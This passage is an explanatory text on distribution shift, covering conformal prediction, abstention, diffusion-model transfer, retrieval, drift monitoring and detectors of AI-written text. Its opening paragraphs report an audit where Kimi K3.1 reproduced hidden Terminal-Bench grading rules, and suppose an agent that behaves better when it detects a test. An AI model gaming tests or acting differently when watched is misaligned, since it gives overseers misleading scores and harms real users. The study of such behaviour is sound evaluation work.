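Leaks can also affect how an agent behaves during a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still followed the rule.

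The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro and found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked. An automatic judge identified the rules, so the exact counts are uncertain, but chance does not easily explain a match on four unstated ranges.

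Evidence that a model has memorised a test's content doesn't show that it can detect when it is being tested, or that it behaves better when it does. A model that did this would get a misleading score even with fresh questions and a perfect answer key. For example, suppose an agent checks a caller's identity 99% of the time when it detects a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it detects 80% of the test cases, it will score about 97%, but it will check the identity of only 90% of real callers. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 97% figure more precise without bringing it closer to 90%.

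## What can be done about a shift?

The remedies depend on what the developer knows about the deployment distribution Q. Without any information, the developer can only prepare for many possibilities. Unlabelled inputs from Q, such as recent prompts without correct answers, show which cases have become more common. With examples that include correct outputs, the developer can adapt the model itself, and a continuing stream of data shows when Q changes again.

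### Preparing for an unknown shift

The usual precaution is to train on broader data. Suppose the training distribution P has equal amounts of data from 20 domains, and the users' distribution Q is an unknown mixture of the same 20. No case can be more than 20 times as likely under Q as under P. If the model errs in 1% of cases under P, it therefore errs in at most 20% under Q, even if all its errors are in one domain and users ask about nothing else. If that domain were only 0.1% of the training data, the density ratio could reach 1,000, and the 1% error rate would give no useful limit on errors under Q.

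This calculation assumes that nothing changes within each domain. It does not cover a 21st domain or facts that change after training. Variety can still help with new combinations of familiar parts, as it did for video models, but no comparable limit applies in that case. When the training budget is fixed, adding domains also leaves fewer examples for each one.

Developers can also construct plausible versions of Q by transforming cases from P, as Cheng and colleagues propose. For example, a hospital that expects a scanner with higher contrast could raise the contrast of all its old scans. Unlike importance weighting, this can produce cases outside the support of P while keeping the anatomy realistic. But if the new scanner also blurs fine detail, the altered scans won't prepare the model for that unless the hospital anticipated the blur and added it too.

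### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the correct one at a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any model, but it requires a score for how badly an answer fits and calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the answer.

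Suppose the correct answers to nine calibration questions have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and we want 80% coverage. If a new question comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and so of being at most 0.8. The set therefore includes every answer with a score up to 0.8. If the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

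The 80% is an average over questions. If a fifth of the questions are hard, the sets might contain the correct answer to 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. If the share of hard questions then rises to half, coverage falls to 57.5%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to correct for this by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio. In the example, suppose the four highest scores and the new question each get a weight of 3, and the other five scores each get a weight of 1, for a total of 20. The new question's weight counts as if its score were infinite, because that score is unknown. Scores up to 0.8 have a combined weight of 14, or 70% of the total, which is less than the required 80%. Scores up to 0.9 have a combined weight of 17, or 85%, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and the set gains the third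 answer. If the new question's weight were above 4.25, all nine calibration scores together would have less than 80% of the total, and the set would have to include every possible answer.

The guarantee requires the same two conditions as importance weighting (unchanged correct answers and shared support), and the density ratios must be correct up to a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage fell from 90.2% without a shift to 82.2% with one. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. But each measurement had only five input numbers, which makes density ratios far easier to estimate than for text.

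Errors in the density ratios weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If the estimated ratios correspond to a distribution Q̂ instead of Q, then, as Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show,

coverage ≥ target − TV(Q, Q̂)

The researchers tested this on a model that predicts abstract features of a robot's next camera view from its recent views and movements. When large movements became more common, the coverage of ordinary 90% sets fell to 55.0%. Correcting with estimated density ratios raised it to 90.9%, but only to 83.8% when the ratios were capped at 5. The correction also reduced the effective number of calibration examples from 500 to about 73. The conditions favoured the correction, because the shift depended on a single number that the researchers had chosen and their estimator had the right mathematical form.

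### Guarantees for language models

Density ratios are much harder to estimate for prompts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied safety classifiers, which check prompts for harmful content. To estimate the ratios, Leong trained a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four safety classifiers, this second classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt received the lowest weight allowed. Because the weights were all equal, they corrected nothing, and the output gave no warning. Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers raised coverage under a shift over time by 33 percentage points for one safety classifier and 20.5 for another. Leong did not repeat this measurement for other shifts.

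Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use embeddings of 384 numbers but replace the new question's weight in the formula with the largest weight of any calibration question. This prevents one unusual prompt from forcing the prediction set to include every answer. They calibrated 16 open models on exam questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models this happened on more than half. The new method raised every model's median coverage with only modestly larger sets.

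With the changed formula, coverage can fall short of 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between similar prompts. The models were also older, such as Llama 2, and each question had six fixed options. Open-ended answers would need a different kind of score.

Mild shifts may need no correction. *COFT* (2026) reports that, with a 90% coverage target, coverage on Llama-2-13B was 91% on familiar prompts, 88% after a change of style and 87% after a change of topic. The estimated density ratios were at most 1.4, which can raise a 10% miss rate to at most 14%. If those estimates were right, coverage was guaranteed to be at least 86%.

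For longer answers, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models to judge each claim, and deletes doubtful claims so that, with a chosen probability, none of the remaining ones is false. It sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each type of medical question. If the guarantee holds at 90% in every group, it also holds at 90% for any mix of groups, provided that the questions within each group don't change. The method therefore needs no density ratios to handle a change in the mix. However, a small group has few calibration examples, so the method may have to delete more true claims.

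Weighting by the question doesn't help if the questions stay the same but the model answers them differently. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* studies a case where the prompt also contains other participants' opinions. Every question is as common as before, so all the weights are 1, but the opinions change the model's answers. Counting the opinions as part of the input would turn this into covariate shift, but the density ratio would then require a stable distribution of opinions, which doesn't exist if someone keeps choosing new ones to mislead the model. Updating the model also makes old calibration scores unreliable, even if users send the same prompts.

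### Declining to answer

Another option is for the model to answer only when it is confident enough. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) shows that unlabelled prompts are enough to control how often it declines. For example, suppose the model answers 99 recent prompts and each answer gets an uncertainty score. If the model then declines whenever the score is above the 90th lowest, it will decline about 10% of future prompts from the same distribution. This doesn't limit how many of its answers are wrong, which would require labels. Dobriban notes that statistical methods of this kind are mostly still in the research phase.

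In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee both a maximum error rate among the answers and a minimum share of prompts answered. Without the second requirement, a system could meet the first by answering almost nothing. Their method uses labelled examples from P to certify the error rate and unlabelled inputs from Q to certify the share answered. For both, halving the margin of uncertainty takes about four times as much data.

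In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could issue a certificate in 583 when it had the exact density ratios but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was wrong. When Liu and colleagues calibrated the method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, which uses news articles, it issued no certificates. This is better than a false guarantee, but an operator would still need labelled news questions to find out how reliable the system was.

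### Adapting a diffusion model

A developer can use examples of the desired outputs to change what the model generates. But fine-tuning a large diffusion model on a few hundred images often makes it memorise them. In *Transfer Learning for Diffusion Models*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead keep the original model unchanged and add a correction to its score function.

Let pₜ and qₜ be the densities after adding the same noise to P and Q. Since the noise works identically in both cases,

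qₜ(x) = pₜ(x) · E[ q(X₀)/p(X₀) | Xₜ = x ]

Here E averages over the clean images from P that could have produced the noisy image x. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

score for Q = score for P + ∇ log E[ q(X₀)/p(X₀) | Xₜ = x ]

A classifier that tells examples of P from examples of Q provides the density ratios, and a second small network learns to predict their average from the noisy image. For the two bell curves one unit apart, with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise described earlier, the correction is exp(−t/2) at every point. It pushes each sample to the right, weakly while noise dominates (0.08 at t = 5) and almost at full strength near the end of sampling (0.995 at t = 0.01).

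Ouyang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated Q made of two round clusters of points. With 1,000 examples from Q, samples from the guided model had an average likelihood of 0.673 under Q, compared with 0.335 for fine-tuning. They treat higher as better, but perfect samples from this Q would average only about 0.40, so the guided samples were probably too concentrated around the cluster centres. A model that produced only the most probable point would get the best score on this measure.

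Their test on heart recordings is more convincing. The original model learned from a collection of 21,837 recordings, and the researchers adapted it with about 690 from another collection. The distance in the table is the Fréchet distance, which compares features of real and generated recordings. Lower distances are better. Diversity is the share of real recordings that have a generated one nearby.

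| Method | Distance | Diversity | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 11.01 | 0.37 | 50.2 million |
| Fine-tuning | 12.26 | 0.47 | 50.2 million |
| Guidance | 10.46 | 0.53 | 2.8 million |

The generated recordings were also useful as extra training data. A heart-condition classifier reached an AUROC of 0.953 with recordings from the guided model and 0.941 with recordings from the fine-tuned one.

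*Guided Transfer Learning for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Kleutgens, Battiloro and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to text. The model starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in. A direct version of the method would evaluate each of 30,522 possible tokens at each of 512 positions, or about 15.6 million options per step. The paper's method instead chooses one position at a time and considers only the few hundred tokens that are most likely there under the original model.

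The original model was trained on abstracts from computer science and mathematics, then adapted to physics. Guidance got better MAUVE scores than fine-tuning with every amount of physics text tested, from about 800 passages to about 80,000, although its quality also fell sharply at 800. The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends fine-tuning when there is plenty of target data. Fine-tuning went through the smallest set up to 400 times, which encourages memorisation, so stopping earlier might have reduced the gap.

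Guidance became unreliable when the domains had too little in common. With no physics in the original training data, strong guidance made the text worse. When that data included 5% or 25% of the physics abstracts, quality held up much better. Guidance needs the domains to have shared support because the density ratio can't bring back a physics term that the original model never ranks among its likely tokens.

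### Fine-tuning and retrieval for language models

Autoregressive language models are usually adapted through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new style or task, but it can also make the model lose older abilities, as happened in the month-by-month updates on web pages. Mixing in old pages reduces this forgetting but can slow the learning of new material.

LoRA can limit the damage by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A company can then use the additional weights for maintenance logs and switch them off for news articles. This works only if the system can classify each request correctly, and a prompt that mixes the two still requires a model that can handle both.

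Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that seem relevant to the model's prompt, leaving its weights unchanged. This suits conditional shift when the new answer is written down somewhere. After a change in Scottish consumer law, a company can replace one document without retraining its chatbot, and the model's other knowledge is unaffected. But the search may return the old law, or the model may ignore the passage and repeat what it learned in training. Retrieval helps less when the model lacks a skill, since a manual about ships' engines may not enable it to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

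### Watching a stream

After deployment, a monitor can compare recent data with a reference sample. Leong's monitor takes the scores that a safety classifier gives to the latest 100 or 200 prompts and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the reference scores (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, it raised an alarm after the shift and none in a matching run without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift.

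These were large shifts, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. The monitor detected a change in the scores, but they may have changed because the classifier was responding correctly to different prompts, so the results don't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic, unless Leong set the threshold using similar traffic.

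Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 100 independent tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. A betting test avoids this problem. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money, uses each new case to bet that the distribution has changed, and raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 units. If the bets are fair when nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

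An alarm alone doesn't show how to correct the model's confidence, but if correct answers arrive later, the developer can recalibrate on recent cases. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that does this continuously. For 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the prediction sets contain the correct answer, the method raises its target coverage a little after each miss and lowers it by a ninth as much after each success. If misses are too frequent, the sets grow until the long-run miss rate returns to 10%, whatever the shift. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so there may be many misses just after a sudden change.

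### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tried it on detectors of AI-written text, which face a new shift whenever a company releases a language model. They used scientific abstracts and versions of them rewritten by language models. A conventional detector trained on one model's text almost always recognised at least 89% of that model's sentences, but often did much worse on other models' sentences. For example, a detector trained on Llama 3.3's text recognised only 55% of the sentences from gpt-oss-120b.

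Commercial detectors had the same problem. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the detector Pangram flagged only 34% of its abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written, though it had been nearly perfect on older models. An update in May greatly improved its detection rate. Pangram had reported a rate of 99.5% for GPT-5.4, and Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompts or text lengths may explain the difference.

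One adaptive detector starts with known human text and a batch of unlabelled submissions. It looks for a rule that accepts all the known human text and as little of the batch as possible. New human submissions resemble the known human text, so the rule has to accept them too, and it rejects the AI text. When the batch included text from a new language model, the detector caught about as much AI writing as a conventional detector trained on labelled examples from that model, and sometimes more.

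Human writing also changes over time. To measure the effect without risking AI text in the sample, Ren and colleagues trained a conventional detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. The share of human sentences it correctly recognised fell from 85.9% in 2010 to 73.4% in 2020. For this shift, they reversed the adaptive method by using AI text as the known class, and its rate hardly changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%. However, this version was worse at detecting AI text.

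So the method requires someone to know which kind of writing has stayed the same, and a wrong choice can make adaptation harmful. Suppose a batch contains 600 human texts in a new style and 400 AI texts. A fixed detector that wrongly flags 15% of the human texts and misses 10% of the AI texts makes 130 mistakes. If the new human style differs clearly from the old one, an adaptive detector that relies on old human text can satisfy its rule by flagging the whole batch, which makes 600 mistakes.

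A language model that learns from its own answers has a similar weakness under conditional shift. If the law on refunds changes and a chatbot trains on its most confident answers to new questions, it will learn the old law more firmly. Adaptation can also go wrong if a batch is unrepresentative, for example because one person sent a thousand similar prompts.

A small labelled sample can reveal such failures before they reach users. For example, a developer could run the old and adapted models on 200 recent cases with known answers. The adapted model might correct 20 of the old model's errors and introduce 5 new ones. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about once in 500 such tests.
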